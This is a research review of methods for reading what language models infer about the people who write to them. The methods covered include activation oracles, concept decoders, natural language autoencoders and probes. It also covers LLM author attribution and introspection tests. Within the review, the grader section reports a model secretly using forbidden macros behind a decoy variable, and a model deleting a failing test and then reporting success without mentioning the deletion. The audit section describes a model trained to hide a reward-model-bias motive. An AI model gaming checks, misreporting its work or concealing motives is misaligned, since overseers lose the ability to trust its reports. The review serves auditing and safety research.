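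They also tested whether the reader's answers were connected to what the target model did. They adjusted the hidden states step by step until the reader changed its answer, say from Switzerland to Lebanon, then put the adjusted states back into the target model. The target model's behaviour usually changed too when the reader used the states from every layer, but often hardly changed when the reader used only layer 15. The two readers were about equally accurate on ordinary conversations, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Part of the difference may be due to adjusting every layer being a much larger intervention than adjusting one.

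In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues identified small groups of neurons that influenced which country the model assigned to a user. In one case, the user's message described a breakfast of kimchi stew. Strengthening 14 neurons associated with France made the target model more likely to write "France" in the infobox, and the reader's answer shifted in the same direction. The message hadn't changed, so a reader that only guessed from the user's words should have kept answering "South Korea". The experiment covered only three countries, but it is among the better evidence that such a reader responds to what the target model represents.

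A reader trained on Pan and colleagues' original data was about as accurate on PRISM as one trained on specialised data, and it was nearly perfect on a set of first-person self-descriptions. However, it was considerably worse at changing the model's behaviour.

### Passing the state through named concepts

The readers above give answers without showing what in the hidden state led to them. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to make the answers easier to check by splitting the reader in two. An encoder reduces each token's hidden state **a** to a few active concepts from a list of 32,768, and a decoder answers the question from those concepts alone:

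**a**′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁**a** + b)

The matrix W₁ and the offsets b give every concept a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores, usually 16, and sets the rest to zero. W₂ turns the result back into a vector that the decoder can process. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it selects must help with many questions.

The encoder and decoder first learn from web text. The encoder reads the states from 16 tokens, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. The decoder then trains on SynthSys questions, except those about age and gender, which Huang and colleagues kept for testing. A separate automatic procedure describes each concept in words, based on the passages that activate it most.

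On the age and gender questions, the decoder eventually matched an ordinary LatentQA reader that received the full hidden states. The concepts behind its answers varied in quality. For a user whom the system prompt identified as a woman, they included one that responds to words such as "her", "girl" and "she". For a male user, the concepts Huang and colleagues list respond to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These show roughly why the decoder chose "male", but they hardly amount to an explanation.

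One case concerns a motive that the assistant doesn't mention. Llama-3.1-8B refused 50 harmful requests and typically gave the user's safety as its reason. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support for the decoder's answers, because the description came from a different procedure. But the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may well be active in plenty of text unrelated to the law. The question also invited an answer about self-interest.

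The arithmetic example is stronger. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and times and dates appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is evidence that the concept of dates affects the output.

Huang and colleagues also gave Llama a homework question about a large prime number and a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, while both the decoder and a LatentQA reader often mentioned the hint. But the hint was in the user's message, so anyone who read it could also have suspected that Llama used the hint.

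### Better questions

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace some of the weaknesses of trained readers to Pan and colleagues' questions. Many are about a detail of a long, complicated prompt, and the hidden states may not contain that detail. Training on such questions rewards the reader for guessing and for text inversion, in which the reader reconstructs the prompt from the hidden states and reasons from the text. The questions are also about what somebody wrote in the prompt, not about the model's own reasoning.

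Their replacement starts from a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the chain in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. For example, when the heating company's model reasons about Hale's letter, the first part of its chain might only list the dates on which the boiler lost pressure. In the second part, the model decides to give an exact appointment because this customer will check. A suitable question would be "What is the model about to conclude about the customer?" The reader has to find early signs of that conclusion in the hidden states from the list of dates.

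Bauer and colleagues measured the effect with AObench, a set of eleven tests on which a score of zero means chance performance. Changing only the question dataset raised the score of a Qwen3-8B oracle from 0.244 to 0.310, their largest single improvement. Three further changes brought it to 0.435:

- They trained the oracle to predict text that the target model had written itself, instead of web pages.
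- They used states from five neighbouring layers, a little past the middle of the model, instead of one.
- They doubled the strength of the inserted states.

They describe the new oracle as marginally more capable and substantially more usable. It gives more specific answers and follows instructions better, but it still often makes things up.

One of the eleven tests is especially relevant to inferred authors. It gives the oracle hidden states from identical tokens that followed different text, and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. For example, the tokens could be the signature "M. Hale" under a furious letter and under a cheerful one. The improved oracle did significantly better on this test, which is hard to pass by recognising the tokens alone.

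Bauer and colleagues also found that how researchers phrase a question can hide what an oracle has detected. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance. But when a sycophantic case was paired with an innocent one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case in about 83% of pairs. For a question like "Is this customer angry?", it would be better to compare the probability of "Yes" across letters than to rely on the oracle's answer for any one letter.

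Another remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly. On Taboo, an oracle that read a single state was right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per question and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94% of the accepted words were right, but more than 80% of the questions had no accepted answer.

A linear probe, which is a simpler tool, is sometimes enough. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly outperformed them. If the heating company only wants to know which customers are angry, it could train a probe on a few hundred letters labelled by mood. The trained reader is more useful when nobody knows which trait to ask about, or when there are no labelled letters.

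## What do hidden states say when the reader is given no question?

A reader trained on questions can only report traits that somebody thinks to ask about. If nobody at the heating company suspects that its model has formed a view of Hale's temper, nobody will ask about it. A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in ordinary words without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic has used it to audit Claude models before release.

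### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In this case the code is a piece of English. The method uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, processes a text and supplies a hidden state h from one chosen layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of the vector. It writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
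3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one, reads z and nothing else about the original text. A learned linear adjustment turns its own final hidden state into R(z), an estimate of h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one:

loss = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

The average covers hidden states from a large body of text and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every state to length 1, so only its direction counts. They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), in which h̄ is the average hidden state:

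FVE = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average, h̄, would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. For example, if always producing h̄ gave an error of 0.5 and the trained pair reduced this to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original states from the descriptions. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the reconstruction error only through the words it produces. This training makes a description more probable if it led to a good reconstruction.

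This doesn't work without initial training, because a model that has never received a hidden state in place of a word responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the summary. This initial training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of steps added roughly the same amount.

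Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and described it in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev's verbalizer for Qwen3-8B usually got the topic right but the details wrong. In a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, it described the state at "She" as being about Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions were also a poor way to detect a trait chosen in advance. A judge given only the descriptions identified the gender of the person in a short biography 71% of the time, while a linear probe on the hidden states was right 96% of the time.

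### Why the descriptions need not be readable or true

The loss depends on the description only through R(z), so any string of tokens will do if the reconstructor can turn it back into the right state. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty for moving too far from that style helps preserve it. So far this seems to have kept the descriptions from becoming a private code, since the FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them or translated them into French.

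Ensuring that the descriptions are true is harder. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the objective scores two claims equally if they lead to the same reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "retired admiral" whenever the hidden state came from a letter by an angry engineer. The reconstructor would learn to turn "retired admiral" into that kind of state, and the loss would be low even though the description would mislead anyone who read it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue on these grounds that a good reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to pick out a state.

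*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether a reader can do well on reconstruction while making false claims about the text. The reader, for Qwen2.5-7B, was first trained on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training on reconstruction, its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.68, against 0.70 for a reader that started from normal summaries. Its claims about the text scored under 1% for accuracy, and the normal reader's scored 8%. Anthropic's reader for Claude Opus 4.6 is considerably more accurate.

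Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to judge between true and false descriptions of hidden states. The true description of a state beat descriptions of states from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60% of 35 comparisons against a fluent description with a single claim falsified, where chance would be 50%. So a description can identify its hidden state almost perfectly even though any one claim in it has little support.

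This matters especially for claims about a text's author. At the end of M. Hale's letter, a verbalizer might write (the wording is invented): "Formal British complaint about a faulty boiler, older writer with technical training. Final token 'Hale' completes the signature, so a line break should follow." The researchers who tried false summaries cite earlier work in which the part of the description about the last token mattered far more for reconstruction than the rest. The reconstruction loss therefore depends little on the part where Hale's character would probably appear.

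Training on reconstruction does put some pressure on descriptions to be informative, though. In every warm-start summary, the same researchers included a sentence stating that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never varies gives no information about the state. If "angry" appears for Hale's letter but not for a cheerful one, the word probably helps the reconstructor, but it could still be the wrong word for whatever differs between the two states.

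### The weight of an unprompted description

An unprompted description can still be better evidence than the answer to a leading question. If a researcher asks a reader whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer, and the reader can give a plausible one without using the hidden state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that public question-answering readers for Qwen3 models were often vague and hallucinated confidently when pressed for specifics. After Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers to answer questions, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%.

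The weight of a readout that mentions Russian depends on this ratio:

P(mentions Russian | model represents the user as Russian) / P(mentions Russian | it does not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader asked a question answers "yes" in 90% of the cases where the model has this view of the user and 30% of the cases where it doesn't. A "yes" is then 3 times as likely when the model has the view. A reader given no question might mention Russian in only 20% and 1% of those cases, which makes a mention 20 times as likely when the model has the view. A reader that misses more cases can therefore provide stronger evidence when it does find something.

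In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied verbalizers to Taboo models, each with its own secret word. On prompts that asked for the secret, the descriptions contained the model's own word at 12–25% of token positions and another Taboo model's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the prompts were identical and included none of the words. The verbalizers also couldn't have learned the secrets in training, because they were trained only on the original, unaltered models.

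The advantage shrinks if someone reads many descriptions and picks out the striking ones. If 1% of descriptions falsely mentioned Russian, describing every token in a 1,000-token transcript would produce about ten false references to it, and a reader who kept looking could find others to Polish or Greek. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes, and trust a specific claim more when it recurs at several tokens.

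### Authors the model can't describe when asked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions of hidden states recovered facts that the context implied, and found that the descriptions included user traits such as gender and occupation. Performance on the five tests, which also covered other kinds of information, improved during training for all three Claude models studied. But the researchers say that a language model given the full text would probably do well too. The tests can show that one reader is better than another, but not that reading hidden states is better than reading the conversation.

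*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* makes that comparison for Qwen3-8B, using three properties of authors:

- the age group of bloggers (10–19, 20–29 or 30 and over)
- the native language of people who had written essays in English, with nine possible languages
- the period in which a book was written, between 1700 and 1920

The researchers removed any document that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen to identify each property, wording the question 32 different ways. They gave Qwen either the document or verbalizer descriptions of its own hidden states at a few random points in the document. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

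This comes close to directly demonstrating an unvoiced perspective, since Qwen's hidden states seem to hold information about an author that Qwen fails to give when asked. But the verbalizer's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, and may instead have taught it to make inferences about authors that Qwen would not make in reply to a direct question. The result also may not extend to stronger target models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for a reader to add.

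All the scores rose over the first 100 training steps. From step 100 to step 500, reconstruction continued to improve, but accuracy on bloggers' ages stayed flat and accuracy on historical period fell. The loss may reward recovering other content more than facts about the author. The hidden states may also contain little information about age, as even Opus 4.8 did worse on age than on the other two properties. Hale's old-fashioned English may be easier to recover than Hale's age.

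### The user who was "really" Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer to find out why. In one transcript, it described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

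They then counted references to languages in the verbalizer's descriptions for five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote anything in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

The references began before any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. Someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers later found such data in the training set.

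This is probably the best example of what a reader can do without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what they could have asked a question-answerer to learn the same thing. The descriptions also led to a specific hypothesis that people could check without the reader.

The discovery doesn't show what the model represented about the user. The faulty data could have taught it to represent the user as a Russian speaker, or only to prepare a reply in Russian when a prompt read like a translation. Either state could produce a description full of references to Russian. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about another of Anthropic's case studies, in which an apparent belief could instead be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output.

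### An imagined grader

A model can also represent its grader, which may be a program or another model that scores its output during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with that model, describes rare cases in which hidden states appeared to contain unwritten reasoning about a grader.

In one case, the task prohibited macros. The model used them anyway and put an unused variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Descriptions of the states at that variable referred to a signal for potential checkers and a trick to hide what the code did. In another case, the model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions at about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, and some of these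 mentioned worries about a penalty.

The system prompt in the second case mentioned rewards, so the verbalizer's references to grading could have come from there. Anthropic also checked the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder and found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too limited to learn one. That is plausible, but the verbalizer's descriptions remain the only evidence that the model was aware of a grader. Anthropic didn't test whether this apparent awareness affected the output.

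A later audit seems more informative because the verbalizer could not have copied the idea from the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports apparent reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. The verbalizer could still have inferred a grader because the task looked like a test.

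### A model with a hidden motive

Nobody can check a readout about a grader against what the model really thinks, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on a model whose motive they knew, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (models that score answers during training). One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that all its odd behaviour was meant to please reward models.

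The researchers trained an autoencoder for this model on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. They read the hidden state at the Assistant token, which marks the start of the model's turn, on nine prompts that ranged from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe. As the autoencoder trained, its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often, and some named the Oxford study.

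The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, however, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. A faint cue in the hidden state might have been enough for it to produce the name. This possibility doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to expose the motive, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what the model represented at that token.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next gave the investigation to auditing agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent won if it established that the model knew its behaviours exploited biases in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder won 12–15% of the time and those without it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read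 the autoencoder's descriptions across the response and found references to known reward-model biases, most often at the Assistant token.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the agents still failed in more than four audits out of five. The autoencoder mainly helped them connect an odd behaviour with the motive, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. It did not help when they could search only the pre-training data, because a search for "reward model" led almost straight to the invented documents.

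### The layer that the reader sees

This result depended on the choice of layer. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a representation of reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for their main readers, often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The earlier research had also failed to find the general concept at later layers. Possibly the model has by then turned the motive into a specific plan, such as adding chocolate, and the later state no longer contains the motive. An auditor who didn't already know where to look could easily have chosen the wrong layer and found a collection of quirks without the motive behind them.

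*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a similar problem in Qwen3-8B. A verbalizer trained on layer 24 named six secret words from the Taboo game more reliably when given a state from an earlier layer. The researchers then built a verbalizer that receives states from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This version found the six words more often and did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a weighted average of the states at earlier tokens improved accuracy in identifying a book's historical period, perhaps because clues to the period are scattered throughout the text.

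### Characters instilled by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also give a model a persona, which may then be present whoever the user is. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from a fine-tuned copy's, as Karvonen and colleagues had done, but gave the difference to a verbalizer. This method recovered the secret word from most of the Taboo models they tested.

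The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so their hidden states cannot depend on anything the user writes. A readout from those tokens is about the character the model brings to every conversation, whereas a readout from the end of Hale's letter could reflect either that character or Hale.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips. The verbalizer did better than a baseline without access to the hidden states but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

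Their method requires a verbalizer trained only on whole states to describe the difference between two states. They tested this with word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", they calculated king − man + woman and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across four models, 80–87% of descriptions contained the right word when the states came from the words themselves, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The heating company could likewise subtract the state for a cheerful customer's letter from the state for Hale's, though the difference between two people may be less clear-cut than the difference between a king and a queen.

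Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration that covers Llama 70B and Gemma 27B, includes a ready-made scenario called "Persona Drift". Using the method on long conversations takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizers for these open models generate about 130 tokens for every token they describe. Torrielli and colleagues avoided most of this compute by using the structure of the chat to choose which positions to read. On three of their four datasets, reading 5% of the positions kept about 96% of the success rate achieved by reading all of them. They were looking for threats such as planted instructions, lies and hidden words, so the best positions for finding a model's impression of its user may be different.

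## What can be learned by asking a model who it thinks is writing?

Asking a model who wrote a text takes much less compute than describing its hidden states token by token, and doesn't require access to them. Anyone at the heating company could paste in M. Hale's letter and ask, even with a commercial model whose internals only its developer can inspect.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest way is to add a question after the text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt adapted from earlier work by Robin Staab and colleagues. The prompt describes the model as an expert in online profiling, presents an author's comments as material for a guessing game, and requests step-by-step reasoning and then the top three guesses for one attribute. Given Hale's letter instead of the comments, the model might guess "60–75, 45–60, over 75"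 for age, citing "inst." and "Yours faithfully" (an invented answer).

A base model, which has had only pre-training, is better at continuing documents than at answering questions, so the researcher adds an unfinished sentence after the letter: "The person who wrote this letter is a ..." The model might continue with "retired engineer". A base model has no assistant character that could decline to answer. However, the added sentence introduces a second writer, someone who comments on letters, and the model predicts what that person would write. A commentator might call Hale a crank even if the model, while reading the letter, represented Hale as an ordinary customer with a good case.

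The third way is to fix the possible answers and compare the probabilities the model gives them:

share(*a*) = P(*a* | letter, question) / Σ_b P(*b* | letter, question)

The sum runs over all the permitted answers. If the model gives "over 60" a probability of 0.30, "40 to 60" 0.10 and "under 40" 0.02, the shares are 71%, 24% and 5%. These shares can reveal a weak leaning that a single written answer would not show, but they leave out the remaining 58% of the probability, most of which might have gone to "I can't tell". As with patched states, it also helps to check the model's default answer, here by asking the same question about a bland letter.

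### What models can infer from text alone

In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary online comments. *SPARC* (2026) recounts that they used 520 real Reddit profiles, labelled by hand for eight attributes, and found that the models could do this without having memorised the text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) adds that a skilled human investigator would also recognise the clues, and that the models mainly make the work cheaper.

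For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete private ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users stated such facts, then had Llama-3.3-70B infer the facts from the rest. Llama's weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

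Llama's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical content as a sign of a man and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. It misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. So it might well call Hale a man because of the gauge readings. If Hale is a woman, that answer would be wrong about her but could still accurately describe the author Llama inferred.

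The strongest recent models can often name the author of a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without web access, other writing samples or a list of candidates, and asked for a name, a confidence level and a list of observations with supporting quotations. One test used 15,136 peer reviews that had never been public, written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

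A model's success at identifying a writer depends heavily on how much of that person's writing it has probably seen. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 69% of comments from Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% from users with none. Longer texts were also easier to attribute. A model is therefore very unlikely to name Hale, who has written one short letter and, as far as anyone knows, published nothing.

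Knowing who works on a topic explains only part of this ability. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent research papers and had Opus 5.5 name two people who might work on each problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. In their explanations, the models mention the kinds of traits that make up an inferred author. For one review in a Nature journal, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of economic growth and happiness, and British spelling combined with faintly non-native syntax.

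A wrong name can also be informative. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. When she tried passages by friends who had published little, Claude named other members of the same social circle. It had apparently picked up something about the group's style, and might have correctly answered a question about the writer's background.

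Agents with web search are also good at identifying people, but they provide weaker evidence about hidden states. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News from profiles without direct identifiers, and 90% of its identifications were correct. The agent found candidates online and checked them one by one, so its success doesn't show what a model represented while reading a user's posts.

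### When the model doesn't answer

The User Gender models learned in training to deny what they represent about the user. It is harder to tell whether an ordinary model is withholding an answer or doesn't have one.

The forum post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to identify authors much more often than Opus 4.7 had. When it did guess, it never named the post's author, whom Opus 4.7 had often recognised. Some commenters thought Anthropic had trained the model to hold back, while others thought its ability to identify authors had declined. One had noticed that Claude sometimes came close to the right person in its reasoning, then gave up in its final answer. This could mean that the model was concealing its guess or that it lacked confidence in it.

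An earlier post, *Claude knows who you are* (2026), reports that Claude said it knew nothing about its user but could name the user from a writing sample. This is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because the post advises readers to use a separate chat to ask Claude what it knows about them. Claude has no sample of their writing in that chat, so its denial may be true.

Refusals can also depend on how people access the model. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable 5.2 for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, a programming tool, but for only 14 through a more direct connection. The model and the comments were the same, so the difference probably has little to do with what Fable 5.2 could infer about the commenters.

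### The question starts a new computation

Even a candid and accurate answer does not measure the hidden states behind an earlier reply. When the company's model drafts its reply about the boiler, it may never estimate Hale's age because the reply doesn't require it. If someone then asks about Hale's age, the model can draw on the KV cache for every word of the letter, pick out "inst." and estimate the age for the first time. The hidden states at earlier tokens stay the same, but the answer comes from new ones that the model computes after reading the question.

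The earlier states may well contain information about age, but finding it requires a different method. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a predictor estimated the ages of 300 synthetic Reddit authors from a small sample of a Qwen model's recurrent state, a running memory of the text so far. The predictor did not receive the text itself, and its estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The state therefore contained clues to age, but Qwen may not have combined them into an estimate.

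Reasoning adds more computation after the question. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at the maximum. The additional correct answers depended on reasoning after the question, so they are not evidence that Fable 5.2 had recognised those authors while reading. When the researchers ran the Reddit test five times, the model gave the same name every time for only a third of the comments, and most changes were from one wrong name to another. In those cases, it may never have settled on a particular author.

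### Measuring the state before and after

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) measures how closely a model's rating of its own affective state, such as happiness, matches what a probe finds in its hidden states before the question is asked. The paper does not study the model's inferences about who is writing.

Martorell and Bianchi used eight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. They built probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each probe was a direction found by contrasting responses written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. To check the probes, they steered the models along these directions and had a separate model judge which of two responses was, for example, happier. The judge picked the intended response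 63–97% of the time, depending on the model and the state.

After every turn, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 in a copy of the conversation, so the question could not affect later turns. They calculated the rating from the model's probabilities for the ten digits:

rating = Σ_i *i* × P(*i*)

They also read the probe twice, first as an average over the assistant's response before the question, and then at the token where the answer to the question began.

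The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier state. Martorell and Bianchi found a significant positive association between the two in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, where the earlier reading explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. The later reading had a significant positive association with the ratings in 19 combinations, where it explained an average of 13.6%. Averaging only significant results tends to overstate the effect, so they also averaged over all 32 combinations, which gave 1.0% and 8.4%. As conversations went on, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe readings fell.

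The question itself moved the state that the probe measured. Martorell and Bianchi compared the token where the answer began with the token where the assistant's next ordinary reply began, two positions that differ only in the preceding user message. The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. But the rating closely matched only the state after the rating question. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last response barely improved the match with the earlier state.

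To test which state the rating depends on, they also steered Llama 3B, one of the smaller models, along each probe's direction, either only before the question or only from the question onwards. Steering before the question moved the probe readings a great deal, but it changed the ratings for wellbeing, interest and impulsivity by at most 0.04 points. The focus rating changed by 0.81 points. Steering from the question onwards had 68–104% of the effect of steering throughout. This is stronger evidence than the associations, but it comes from one small model.

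These findings warrant caution because the models were compressed versions, none was very large, and they had to answer with only a number and no reasoning. A probe that reads the state just before the answer may also partly detect the number the model is about to give, which would inflate the later association.

Asking a model about the author it has inferred can change the state a researcher wants to measure, so the researcher has to measure that state before asking. If the company wanted to know whether its model's answer about Hale's age reflected an earlier estimate, it could apply an age probe before and after the question and compare both readings with the answer. It should also ask an unrelated question to see how much any question changes the probe's reading.

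The 2.0% figure does not apply here. The evidence for Hale's age stays in the letter, so a model can work it out again. Its answer may agree with an earlier estimate much better than these ratings agreed with earlier moods, but that would not prove that the answer came from the earlier estimate. The ratings in this study were also not very specific. A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and models that rated their own state higher also tended to rate the user's higher. A rating of Hale's anger could therefore partly reflect other emotions or the tone of the whole conversation.

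### Does the model know more than another reader of the same text?

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a test for whether a model's report about itself draws on privileged self-access. The report must be more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. They compare a report that fails this test to that of a person who reads a thermometer and correctly announces a fever. The announcement depends on the person's internal state, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

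For the boiler letter, the test must be about the model's own behavior, not about Hale, since another model could be better at guessing Hale's age. The company could ask its model whether it would address Hale as "Mr" or "Ms", then have it write a number of replies and count how often it uses each title. A second model would read the same letter and predict the first model's choice. If the second model's predictions were just as accurate, the first model's answer would not show that it knows anything about itself that an outsider couldn't infer from the letter.

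Song and colleagues applied the test to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. However, temperature is hard for a model to judge because it affects the choice of token after the model has computed its probabilities, so the hidden states don't directly indicate it. Failing this test doesn't imply that a model would fail to report something its hidden states do represent, such as its estimate of an author.

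Other tests have had mixed results. In an experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In another experiment, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. Binder's result is more encouraging for the "Mr" or "Ms" test, but it required special training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Binder's model could also have succeeded by simulating what it would do, without inspecting any representation of its own.

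A more relevant example comes from Desai and colleagues, who gave a model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the conference reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. But one model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, so much of what looks like self-knowledge may reflect how well known a person is, which an outsider could also judge.

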